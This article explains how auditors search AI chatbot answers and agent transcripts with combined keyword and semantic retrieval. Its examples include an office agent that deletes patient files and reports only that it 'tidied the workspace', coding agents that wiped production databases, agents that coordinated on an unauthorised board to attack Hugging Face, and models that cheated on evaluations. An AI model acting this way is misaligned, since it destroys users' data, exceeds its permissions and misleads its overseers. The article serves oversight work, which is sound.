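# Auditing AI-generated claims and agent actions with combined keyword and semantic search

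## What an audit searches for, and where

An audit of an AI system checks what the system has already told people or done on their behalf. The auditor works from records, which are stored answers for a chatbot and transcripts for an agent (an AI system that uses tools and decides its own next steps). A transcript contains the messages, tool calls and tool results from one run, plus any reasoning the operator kept. These records usually contain more text than anyone can read, so the auditor searches them and reads what the search returns.

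Hybrid retrieval combines keyword and semantic search. Keyword search scores a text by which of the query's words or strings it contains. Semantic search ranks texts by how close they are to the query in meaning, which a model estimates by turning each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Auditors use hybrid retrieval to find evidence for or against an AI system's claims, and to find dangerous statements or actions in the system's own records.

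### Why an audit needs a search

Suppose a health service runs an AI assistant and has stored 100,000 of its answers. In one of them, the assistant tells an adult that 8 g of paracetamol a day is fine. Britain's NHS, in *How and when to take paracetamol for adults*, allows at most eight 500 mg tablets (4 g) in 24 hours, and a patient leaflet from the manufacturer Accord Healthcare (2023) gives the same maximum. According to emc's *Paracetamol 500mg Tablets (P)*, a product summary, liver damage is possible in adults who have taken 10 g or more, and from 5 g in patients with risk factors.

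One person reading an answer a minute would need about 1,700 hours to read the whole store. Reading a random thousand answers would take two or three days and have a one in a hundred chance of including the paracetamol answer. The service also cannot count on someone else to notice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) points out that failures in private health conversations are invisible to clinicians, family members and regulators.

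Suppose also that the service runs an agent for office work, and that the agent has deleted patient files and written in its closing report that it had "tidied the workspace". Fortune (2025) reported a worse case, described by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, in which the Replit coding agent he was testing wiped a live company database during a freeze on all changes. The following year, a coding agent deleted the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Deleted patient files are easier to overlook than the 30-hour outage at PocketOS, because a month may pass before anyone tries to open them.

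Agent records are also much longer than chatbot answers. Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems, notes that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) says that reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical, and recommends reading a sample closely, then building automated detectors.

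What the auditor reads can depend heavily on the query. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. It first gave outside investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for indicators of the intrusion. It later searched for the board's address, a plain pattern of characters, and found 1,196. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the resulting report, draws on some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 board messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the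 board. But agents also exchanged files in other places, and a search for the board's address would miss any agent that had used only those.

### Claim checking and hazard search

In claim checking, the query is a claim, meaning one statement in an AI output that an auditor can check on its own. The auditor searches an evidence collection, a set of trusted documents such as medicine leaflets, and a judge (a person or a model) reads the retrieved passages and gives a verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a typical setup for scientific claims. The judge is a model that receives the claim and the five highest-ranked evidence sentences, and it answers "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence". Its prompt instructs it to use no outside knowledge and to pay attention to numerical values and units. Units matter in the paracetamol example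 because the Accord leaflet allows 8 tablets and the assistant allowed 8 g, so a judge that compares only the numbers will find that they agree.

A hazard search instead starts with a description of something dangerous, such as "advice to exceed the maximum dose of a medicine", and the auditor searches the AI system's own outputs or transcripts for it. Government evaluators do something similar with agents. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US centre CAISI mentions using AI tools to search transcripts for models cheating on its tests.

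Each task has a drawback that the other avoids. Claim checking treats every claim the same way, so it requires no guess about what has gone wrong, but 100,000 answers may hold half a million claims, and each one needs a search and a verdict. A single hazard search covers the whole store, but only for a hazard that somebody thought of. For the health assistant, it makes sense to combine the two by searching the store for statements about paracetamol doses and then checking each one against the leaflet.

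The office agent needs both as well. If it says it "tidied the workspace", the evidence for or against that claim is in the transcript's tool calls and their results. A hazard search limited to the agent's messages would cover only the agent's own description of its work.

### Unsupported, false and hazardous claims

People who discuss AI errors often run these three together. They come apart easily.

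A claim is unsupported when the evidence collection neither confirms nor contradicts it. For example, suppose the assistant writes that most people find capsules easier to swallow than tablets. The NHS page lists both forms without comparing how easy they are to swallow. The claim may well be true, and believing it harms no one.

An auditor shows that a claim is false by finding evidence that contradicts it. For example, "You must take paracetamol with food" is false because the same page allows it with or without food, though the error is harmless for almost everyone.

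A claim is hazardous if acting on it could seriously harm someone, even if it is well supported and true as a general rule. "Adults can take two 500 mg tablets four times a day" matches the official advice, but following it could seriously harm someone who weighs 43 kg. Frimley ICB's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025), a bulletin from a local health board in England, records deaths from paracetamol toxicity among patients under 50 kg who were prescribed that dose. One product summary on emc limits adults of that weight to 2 g a day. The NHS page tells people under 50 kg to check their maximum, but in a separate sentence. If a search returned only the dose sentence, the judge would have no reason to object to the claim.

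The 8 g answer is an easy first example because it is both false and hazardous. An audit that counted only false claims would catch it but miss the case of the 43 kg patient.

The share of claims counted as unsupported also depends on the judge. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, ran two automatic judges on 2,000 claims. The checking model MiniCheck marked 28.8% as unsupported, and a general language model marked 11.0%. Both marked the same 8.7% as unsupported, and at least one marked 31.1%. The study rightly treats neither judge as authoritative, because the true rate could lie anywhere between 8.7% and 31.1%, or outside that range if both judges make the same mistakes.

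### What an empty result means

A ranked search almost always returns something, since some passage has to be the closest match, so an auditor counts a result as empty when nothing in it is relevant to the query.

When a search in claim checking returns nothing, the auditor still knows which claim lacks evidence. The auditor usually marks it "unsupported" and can pass it to a pharmacist. *LLMpedia* (2026), which measures the factual accuracy of encyclopedia articles written by a language model, allows its judge to mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. According to the paper, a naive judge without this rule treats a missing mention as a contradiction and inflates the count of false claims.

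*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) departs from that convention by also using the verdict REFUTE for a claim when a thorough search of the collection finds nothing. This is reasonable when the collection is complete on the matter. For example, a medicine that does not appear in a full register of licensed medicines is not licensed. A handful of leaflets is far from complete, so the rule would count the remark about capsules as false. Two auditors could check the same answers against the same leaflets and report very different numbers of false claims, so auditors have to state in their reports which convention they used.

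*OpenFC* (2026), a system that checks claims by open web search, adds a verdict for cases where credible sources disagree. Its "not enough information" verdict covers vague claims, evidence too indirect to settle the claim, and evidence the search could not find. An auditor would benefit from recording which of these applied, because a better search might help only in the last case.

In hazard search, an empty result can mean either that the whole store contains nothing of the kind or that the search missed it, and the result alone doesn't show which. Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were refusing tasks in a cybersecurity test, so they searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual review showed that models refused in varied language and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. If they had relied on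 the keyword count, they would have underestimated the problem without any sign of the error. A search for "8 g" would similarly miss the health assistant's advice if it recommended sixteen 500 mg tablets.

### Recall, precision and nDCG@10

Three measures describe how well a search did. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search returned. Precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores the first ten results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant items are nearer the top.

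For the arithmetic, let the store contain five answers with a dangerous paracetamol dose instead of one, and let a search return ten answers, with dangerous ones at ranks 1, 3, 6 and 10. Precision is 4/10, or 0.4. Recall is 4/5, or 0.8, since one dangerous answer is still in the store. For nDCG@10, each relevant result at rank r earns

1 / log2(r + 1)

so that rank 1 earns 1, rank 3 earns 0.5, rank 6 earns 0.36 and rank 10 earns 0.29. The sum is 2.15. A perfect search would have put all five dangerous answers at ranks 1 to 5, for a sum of 2.95. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.73.

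Here is that search, A, beside two others that also return ten answers from the same store:

| Search | Ranks of the dangerous answers | Precision | Recall | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

On nDCG@10, B nearly ties with A and easily beats C. That ranking is right for ordinary web search, where someone who wants one good page will open the first result or two and doesn't care how many other good pages exist. An auditor who means to read all ten results should prefer C to B, because C finds one more dangerous answer and its poor ordering adds only a few minutes.

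An audit therefore usually puts recall first. The auditor has to draw a conclusion about the entire store, and every relevant item the search misses makes the store look safer than it is. In the earlier example of a single 8 g answer among 100,000, a search that returns 500 answers including that one has a precision of 0.2%. That would be very poor for a web search engine, but it lets the auditor find the dangerous answer with about eight hours of reading. A search that returns everything has perfect recall but leaves the auditor with 1,700 hours of reading, so the practical aim is the highest recall that the reading time allows.

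Claim checking is a partial exception. When the judge receives only the top five sentences, their ranking matters a good deal, because a decisive sentence ranked sixth can't affect the verdict.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the collection. In claim checking this choice can settle the verdict. The Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, in *Kan paracetamol gevaarlijk zijn?*, gives the usual maximum on Dutch leaflets as six 500 mg tablets a day, or 3 g, so "an adult may take 4 g a day" passes against British leaflets and fails against Dutch ones. Documents also age: the NHS page was due for review in October 2025. In hazard search, the auditor has to make sure that the collection includes tool calls as well as messages.

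2. Split it into passages. One sentence about 8 g is easy to lose in a long answer, and easier still in a transcript of a million tokens. Small passages give more precise matches, but some behaviour shows only across a whole run, as when an agent refuses at first and complies later.

3. Search by both methods, keyword matching (the standard formula is BM25) and semantic matching.

4. Merge the two ranked lists into one.

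5. Judge what came back, by person or by model, with the verdicts defined beforehand.

6. Estimate what the search missed. The table above could give recall only because it stipulated five dangerous answers, and a real auditor does not know that number. Where a detector reports only its hits, Dubois and colleagues advise sampling and reviewing the items it did not flag as well.

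## How keyword and semantic matching score text, and what each misses

Keyword matching scores text by counting words, so an auditor can check any score with a calculator. Semantic matching compares embeddings, and a person can't interpret the individual numbers in them. Auditors run both methods because they make different mistakes. An auditor who knows those mistakes can word queries to avoid some of them and judge which list of results to trust more for a given query.

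### BM25

BM25 scores a passage by adding up points for each query word the passage contains. A word gets more points the more often it occurs in the passage (term frequency), though each repetition adds less than the one before. It also gets more points if it is rare in the whole collection (inverse document frequency, or IDF), so "paracetamol" gets more than "day". Length normalisation lowers the points in long passages, because they are more likely to contain query words by chance.

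For a query word t and a passage d, the points are

IDF(t) × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

where f is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the number of words in d, and L is the average passage length. In a collection of N passages, n of which contain t,

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In BM25, the setting k1 controls how quickly repetitions of a search term stop adding to a text's score, and b controls how much the text's length matters. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) uses k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, described there as the canonical defaults. *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) uses 0.9 and 0.4, the defaults of the research toolkit Anserini. These settings can change a ranking, so the audit should record the values used.

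Take the query "8 g paracetamol" and two passages from the health assistant's store:

- Passage 1 (10 words): "An adult can take 8 g of paracetamol a day."
- Passage 2 (20 words): "You can take paracetamol with or without food, and most people find that paracetamol starts to work within an hour."

Suppose the store holds 100,000 passages averaging 20 words each, and "paracetamol" occurs in 2,000 of them, "8" in 5,000 and "g" in 1,000. Their IDF values are then 3.91, 3.00 and 4.60.

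Passage 1 is half the average length, so with k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75 the length term is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Each query word occurs once, which gives a multiplier of 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × 0.625) = 1.257. The score is 1.257 × (3.91 + 3.00 + 4.60) = 14.5.

Passage 2 has the average length, so its length term is 1. Only "paracetamol" matches, but it occurs twice, so the multiplier is 2 × 2.2 / (2 + 1.2) = 1.375 and the score is 1.375 × 3.91 = 5.4. A single mention would score 3.9, so the second adds only 1.5. More repetition would raise the multiplier further, but never above 2.2.

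The dangerous passage ranks first by a wide margin, as it should, because it happens to use the three words in the query. Small changes in its wording are enough to remove it from first place.

### Exact search

BM25 scores and ranks every passage that contains any of the query words. In this store, that means thousands of passages, and the auditor reads from the top until time runs out. A literal search returns every passage that contains a given string of characters, and only those passages, unranked. OpenAI relied on this when it searched for the address of the agents' message board.

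A regular expression is a literal search that allows variation. The pattern `\b8 ?g\b` finds "8 g" and "8g" but not "18 g", because `\b` matches only at the edge of a word or number and the question mark makes the space optional. It also finds "0.8 g", a harmless dose, because a decimal point counts as an edge, so patterns need testing on real text before use.

Exact search is useful in an audit because an empty result means that the string does not occur in the text searched. An empty first page of BM25 results does not establish this. Exact search therefore suits file paths, commands, account numbers and web addresses, while BM25 suits queries of several words, any of which might be missing from a relevant passage.

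### Bi-encoders and cosine similarity

Most semantic search uses a bi-encoder, a model that reads the query and the passage separately and turns each into one embedding. The search then compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the product of their lengths, so that only direction counts. With embeddings of just two numbers, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 with a passage at (1, 0). Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The 24 models tested in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) produce between 384 and 4,096 numbers per text.

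Developers train these models on examples of related and unrelated texts, adjusting the model until related texts lie close together and unrelated texts lie far apart. "Sixteen tablets a day is fine" can then land near "advice to exceed the maximum dose", even though the two share no words. The search is also fast because the model reads each text separately. The auditor's software embeds all 100,000 passages once, and each new query needs only one more embedding and a round of multiplication.

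The price of that speed is that the model has to compress each passage before anyone has asked a question about it.

### What one vector can hold

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit on this compression. Suppose any k of n passages might be the right answer to some query. Each such set then needs a query vector that scores all its passages at least 2γ above every other passage.

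Consider two different sets. Some passage i belongs only to the first, and some passage j only to the second. The first query vector has to score i well above j, and the second has to score j well above i, so the two vectors can't be close. The proof shows that they lie at least 2γ apart. Now draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. A space of d dimensions (an embedding of d numbers) has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them, so

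d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For a store of 100,000 passages and γ = 0.1, the embedding needs at least 42 numbers if the sets have ten members, 329 if they have a hundred and 2,334 if they have a thousand.

This should worry an auditor less than it seems, because the theorem covers every possible set, including absurd ones, while an auditor asks perhaps a few hundred questions whose right answers have something in common. Weller and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict which sets a model will fail on, and that they have no bound for searches that are allowed some mistakes.

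They built a collection called LIMIT of 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each query asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents are correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly. Even in a version with only 46 documents, the embedding models left some correct documents out of their first 20 results.

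Weller and colleagues attribute much of this to the number of dimensions, and scores did rise with it. But they also found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version if the vectors are optimised directly for its queries, and the models they tested have at least 1,024. Too few dimensions therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the way these models learn to summarise text is a more likely cause. Training on similar examples raised recall in the first ten results only from almost nothing to 2.8%.

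The documents contained the information needed to answer the queries. When the researchers gave all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that could read them together, it answered every query correctly.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found the same loss on a smaller scale. They wrote a thousand versions of one sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the shareholding from 1 to 1,000. The embeddings of neighbouring versions all had similarities close to 1, while embeddings of the numbers alone were easier to tell apart. The sentence embeddings mostly represented the topic and held little information about the figure.

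### SPLADE and ColBERT

SPLADE is one of two designs that fall between keyword and single-vector search. It is a learned form of keyword search, in which a model gives each passage weights for many words in a fixed vocabulary, including related words that the passage doesn't contain. For example, a passage about paracetamol might get some weight for "painkiller".

SPLADE finds some of the passages that BM25 misses, but it also does worse than usual on those queries. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) includes a test of one version of SPLADE on web-search queries for which BM25 had failed to put the right passage in its first 100 results. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.149, which is 56% below its usual score. MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first right result, so a perfect score is 1.

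ColBERT keeps one vector for every token, a design called late interaction. For each token of the query, it finds the most similar token in the passage, and it adds up those best similarities:

S(Q, D) = Σ over query tokens i of max over passage tokens j of (q_i · d_j)

A ColBERT-style model represents a passage with multiple vectors instead of one, so it is more likely to preserve a detail. One such model did much better than the single-vector models on LIMIT, though it was far from solving it. Storing the extra vectors takes more space. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) needed 5.1 GB to index about 306,000 sentences, and between 0.27 and 1.4 GB after compression.

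They also point out that a passage with the wrong dose can still score very well if it matches every other word in the query. A number usually takes up one or two of the query's tokens, and each token can contribute to the sum only once.

### Where keyword matching fails

The worked example shows how fragile a keyword score is. Each row below contains a reworded version of the dangerous passage and its score against the same query, "8 g paracetamol", with the same settings. The harmless passage about food scores 5.4 throughout.

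| Version of the dangerous passage | BM25 score |
|---|---|
| "An adult can take 8 g of paracetamol a day." | 14.5 |
| The same with "acetaminophen" | 9.6 |
| The same with "paracetomol" | 9.6 |
| The same with "8g" as one word | 5.0 |
| The same with "8000 mg" | 4.9 |
| The original sentence inside a 200-word answer | 2.5 |
| "An adult can take sixteen 500 mg tablets a day." | 0 |

Four of the six rewritten versions rank below a remark about food.

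As the last row suggests, paraphrase hurts keyword matching the most, because a passage can give the same advice without using any of the query's words. In *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025), a study of searches over some 3,000 Chinese image captions, BM25 scored an nDCG@10 of 0.67, while the embedding models scored 0.76 to 0.87. The gap was widest for queries that combined several conditions, where a small embedding model beat BM25 on 73% of queries and lost on 7%. Most hazard descriptions are queries of this kind. A dangerous answer can fit the description "advice to exceed the maximum dose of a medicine" without containing any of those words. For the same reason, Dubois and colleagues' keyword search missed the varied refusals that they found by hand.

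Weller and colleagues measured the effect of synonyms by replacing the items in the small LIMIT documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and leaving the queries unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, leaving it below most of the embedding models it had beaten on the original documents. A Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. The original LIMIT result is therefore not enough reason to rely on BM25 alone. An auditor can recover some of the missed matches by adding synonyms to the query, such as acetaminophen (the American name) and common brand names for paracetamol, but can't list every way of describing an overdose.

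The same problem is more extreme across languages. "Un adulte peut prendre huit grammes de paracétamol par jour" gives the same dangerous advice in French and scores 0, or 4.9 if the software strips accents before matching. To find it reliably from an English query, the auditor has to translate the query or use an embedding model trained on both languages.

A passage gets no points for a query word it misspells. In the table, the search still finds the passage with "paracetomol" because the dose matches, but a query for the drug name alone would miss it. Many search engines offer fuzzy matching, which accepts words that differ by a letter or two. This needs care in medicine, since "prednisone" and "prednisolone" are different drugs whose names differ by only two letters. Someone who wants to hide a statement from a search can also misspell a word on purpose.

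The "8g" row shows the effect of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into the units a search matches. A tokeniser that splits only at spaces and punctuation turns "8 g" into two units but "8g" into one, so the passage loses two of its three matches when the space is missing. The same tokeniser may split "co-codamol", a painkiller that combines codeine with paracetamol, into "co" and "codamol".

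Keyword search can mishandle file paths, depending on how the tokeniser splits them. If the tokeniser keeps `/srv/patients/2024/records.db` whole, a search for "patients" misses the path. If it splits at every slash, a search for the full path also returns every log line that mentions some of the pieces. Auditors of agent transcripts should run a few known paths through the tokeniser before searching for unknown ones.

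Embedding models have tokenisers too. Deng and colleagues note that these often split a number such as "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100" before the model processes it. They measured the effect by asking models to choose between a right and a wrong figure, and average accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was no better than chance.

### Where semantic matching fails on negation

"Take paracetamol with food" and "do not take paracetamol with food" share a topic and almost all their words, so a model that learned to group texts by topic will tend to treat them as similar. NevIR, an early benchmark, tests for this using pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries. Guessing scores 25%, and most of the models first tested did no better.

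van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. Large language models that reorder a whole list of candidates scored about 20% better than earlier approaches, though still below people. Only those models and rerankers that read the query together with a document did reasonably well on both NevIR and a second test, of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" The problem also turns up outside English. In *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025), models trained for Amharic often returned the same passages for a query and its negation.

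The largest recent test comes from Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They had a language model edit documents so that each supported the opposite of one original claim, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited text. In one pair, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" in the original and "often remains elevated" in the edited version. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged 90% of the contradictions genuine, and the other 78%.

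When an edit changed less than 2% of the document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. The two embedding models did so in 58% and 56% of pairs, hardly better than chance.

This result does not show that BM25 is better, because the queries in this test are broad topics and both versions of a document count as relevant. BM25 also does not model negation. Its score changes when an edit adds or removes a query word or changes the document's length, and here those changes happened to favour the originals. An auditor looking for evidence against a claim could be worse off with a method that repeatedly ranks the contradicting version lower.

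Embedding search can score a passage that contradicts a claim almost as high as one that supports it, which can help with claim checking. If the assistant tells a patient to take a medicine with food and a leaflet forbids it, the search can still return the leaflet, and the judge can then detect the contradiction. But if the judge receives only five passages and a dozen that agree with the claim rank higher, the leaflet won't be among them.

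Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Negation is Not Semantic*. They searched for scientific abstracts that contradict a biomedical claim, using SciFact, a labelled set of claims, for development. Their embedding-based strategies reached an MRR of 0.023, and their BM25-based system reached 0.750. These scores compare whole pipelines, however. The BM25-based system takes 1,000 BM25 results, keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 patterns of clinical negation, such as "no evidence of", and passes those to a model trained to recognise contradictions.

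This design makes sense for abstracts that report finding no effect, but it wouldn't help with the paracetamol answer, because "adults can take up to 4 g" contradicts "8 g is fine" without using a negation.

### Where semantic matching fails on quantities

Numbers are probably the most serious weakness for a medical audit, since a single digit can separate a correct dose from a poisonous one. Opitz and Michail tested whether embeddings order physical quantities sensibly, so that 2 metres lies closer to 2.5 metres than to 7. The 24 models averaged 68% correct on such comparisons, and the best reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Mass was the hardest quantity on average, and larger models were not clearly better than small ones.

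The two models examined most closely scored "2.5 kilograms" as more similar to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike on the page. Doses of 4 g and 8 g also look very similar.

In an easier test, Deng and colleagues gave 13 models a query such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that were identical except for the figure, 20% in one and 5% in the other. On average, the models chose correctly 54% of the time. They did better on "over" questions than on "under" questions. The test sentences are synthetic and financial, so the exact rate may differ in medicine, but nothing in the result suggests that a model could tell safe doses from unsafe ones.

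BM25 does not help here either, because it can match a number but cannot compare two. A search for doses "over 4 g" favors passages that contain "4", most of which describe safe doses. Fujimaki and Kato report results for searches with numerical conditions on two collections of sentences, one from medical records and one from finance-oriented news articles. Their model, NumColBERT, is a version of ColBERT that gives extra weight to the important numbers in a query.

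| Method | Medical nDCG@10 | Medical recall in first 100 | Financial nDCG@10 | Financial recall in first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| SPLADE | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| ColBERT | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| NumColBERT | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The comparison favors the three learned methods because all of them had trained on material prepared for these two collections. Few auditors have close to the million or so training examples that the two ColBERT models received for the medical test. Even so, the best learned method left 16% of the relevant medical sentences out of its first 100 results.

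Leaving the comparison out of the search is safer. An auditor can search for any statement about how much paracetamol to take, accept that most results will be harmless, and have a program or a judge extract each dose and compare it with 4 g.

### Names, buried sentences and unfamiliar subjects

Embedding models have little information about rare names and identifiers, which may have appeared seldom or never in their training data. EntityQuestions (2021) showed the problem with a set of simple questions about named people and places, on which BM25 beat the embedding models of the time. More recently, *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* found a smaller advantage for BM25, which did better than a small embedding model on 40% of queries for a single person, object, place or concept, and worse on 28%. In some cases, the embedding models missed captions that contained the query word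 for word, and a search for "shoe" ranked a labelled cardboard box above captions that mention shoes.

An auditor who has a batch number, a file name or an unusual drug name should start with keyword or exact search. A semantic search for one run number may well return passages about other runs, because the passages are alike except for the number.

The captions in that study average only 31 tokens. If one vector can lose a detail from a text that short, it is more likely to lose a dangerous sentence in the middle of a long and sensible answer. LIMIT comes closest to measuring this directly, because each of its queries is about one item in a list of up to 50.

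In the caption study, training a model to notice individual keywords as well as overall meaning raised its nDCG@10 on captions from 0.79 to 0.92. However, its scores fell by four or five points out of a hundred on two other collections, of product and video titles. The study calls this the granularity dilemma, in which a model that attends to every detail may fail to identify which one matters most.

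BM25 also scores a sentence lower when it is part of a longer passage. In the table of rewritten passages, putting the 8 g sentence inside a 200-word answer cuts its score from 14.5 to 2.5, only because of length normalisation. Splitting answers into short passages helps both methods, so the procedure does this before any searching.

The standard view that embedding models are also weak on unfamiliar subjects is going out of date. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) repeats this view, stating that BM25 outperforms many embedding models on the specialised collections of BEIR, a benchmark that tests search methods on subjects they did not train on. But when Chauhan and Agarwal tested seven BEIR collections, including scientific claims, nutrition and COVID-19 research, a small embedding model beat BM25 on all seven.

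These are well-known public collections, though, and an organisation's private agent logs may differ much more from a model's training data than an abstract about nutrition does. BM25 can also work better on subjects that are common in that data, as it does for finance.

### Financial text and tables

Akarsu and colleagues compared keyword and semantic search on 23,088 questions with numerical answers about 7,318 financial documents that mix text with tables. BM25, the keyword method, found the right document within its first five results for 64.4% of questions, compared with 58.7% for OpenAI's 3,072-dimension embedding model, text-embedding-3-large. Within the first 20 results, the two were nearly equal, at 79.7% and 79.8%.

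The benchmark's design favors BM25 somewhat. Its makers rewrote the questions to include details such as the company's name and the report year, so that each would have only one right answer, and keyword matching is good at finding such details. Auditors often have them too, as when checking a claim about a particular medicine made by a particular company, but not when they have only a vague description of a hazard. An auditor who reads 20 results per query would also have found the right document equally often with either method.

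Merging the two lists raised the share found in the first five results to 69.5%, which suggests that each method found documents the other had ranked too low.

Asking a language model to improve a query can also make the search worse. The researchers had a model invent a plausible answer to each question, then searched with the embedding of that answer. The share found in the first five results dropped from 58.7% to 54.4%. They attribute the drop to the invented figures, which pulled the search towards the wrong documents. An auditor who searches with a made-up example of a bad dose runs a similar risk.

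Semantic search can do much worse when a document is mostly numbers. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), it found a page containing the answer for only 4.3% of questions, compared with 41.3% for the interactive search system that the paper proposes. Thousands of near-identical figures made the right page hard to pick out. For questions that asked for a single printed figure from a named row and column, semantic search scored 12.5% and the proposed system 70.8%.

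### What both methods miss

Chauhan and Agarwal label a query "Both-Fail" when neither method places a relevant document in its first ten results. For some of these queries, a longer list is enough. For example, an auditor who reads 50 results will find a passage ranked 40th. In other cases, the passage contains little that either method can match to the query.

Unit conversion is one of them. BM25 scored the sixteen-tablet answer at 0, and the embedding measurements give no reason to expect semantic search to rank it above "eight 500 mg tablets", which is a safe dose. In *Beyond Top-K*, pure keyword search and pure semantic search both scored zero on two questions that depended on converting units. A hybrid scored above zero, but two questions are too few to show that merging solves the problem. It is safer to convert the units first and search for each form: 8 g, 8000 mg and sixteen tablets.

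A hazard can also be an omission. Suppose a patient writes that she has taken twenty paracetamol tablets since breakfast, and the assistant replies with tips for a headache. The reply is dangerous because it doesn't tell her to go to hospital. Both methods score the text that is present, which in this reply is about headaches, so the auditor has to search for the patient's message and then read the reply.

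The same approach helps when a hazard follows only from two passages together. The 43 kg patient might mention the weight in one message, and the assistant might recommend the standard dose several messages later. Neither message looks dangerous by itself. BM25 and cosine similarity both score one passage at a time, so neither can score the pair higher than its parts. Scoring every pair is impractical because 100,000 passages make about five billion pairs. An auditor can instead search for low body weights first, then look for doses only in the conversations that the first search finds.

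Agents produce cases that are harder to anticipate. Suppose the office agent moves a folder of patient files to a temporary directory while reorganising a drive, then empties that directory forty steps later to save space. The first tool call only moves the files, and the second deletes them with a command that names only the temporary directory. Agents routinely run commands like that, so a search for "deleted patient files" is unlikely to rank either call highly. To see the loss, the auditor has to trace the files from one call to the other.

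## Merging the two result lists

Each query produces two ranked lists, for example the first 100 passages by keyword matching and the first 100 by semantic matching. Some passages appear on both. The auditor can read every passage on either list (the union), use only one list, or have software merge the two into one ranking. The software can merge them using either the passages' positions (reciprocal rank fusion, or RRF) or their scores (interpolation).

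Most search software merges the two lists because merged lists do better on average. But merging can push one method's top passage so far down that nobody reads it, and in an audit that passage may be the one that matters.

### Reading the union

Two lists of 100 contain between 100 and 200 different passages. An auditor who reads them all sees everything that either method found, so recall on every query is at least as high as the better method's. The auditor has no settings to choose, and the order of the passages doesn't matter.

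Reading all the results takes time. Thirty hazard queries for the health assistant would produce at most 6,000 passages, which a small team could read in 100 hours at a minute each. But checking half a million claims, with up to 200 passages each, would produce as many as 100 million passages. The judge may accept only five per claim, so the audit needs a way to choose them.

### Reciprocal rank fusion

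Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a formula that uses only positions:

RRF(d) = Σ over lists of 1 / (k + rank of d in that list)

A list that doesn't include a passage adds nothing to its score. The constant k is usually 60. Because the formula doesn't use the original scores, it can merge results from any two methods without putting their scores on a common scale.

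That convenience has made reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) the usual choice. Chauhan and Agarwal reviewed software documentation in September 2026 and found that RRF was the recommended or only merging method in Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain's hybrid retriever. OpenSearch averages normalised scores by default. Two auditors using different tools with default settings can therefore get different rankings from the same collection.

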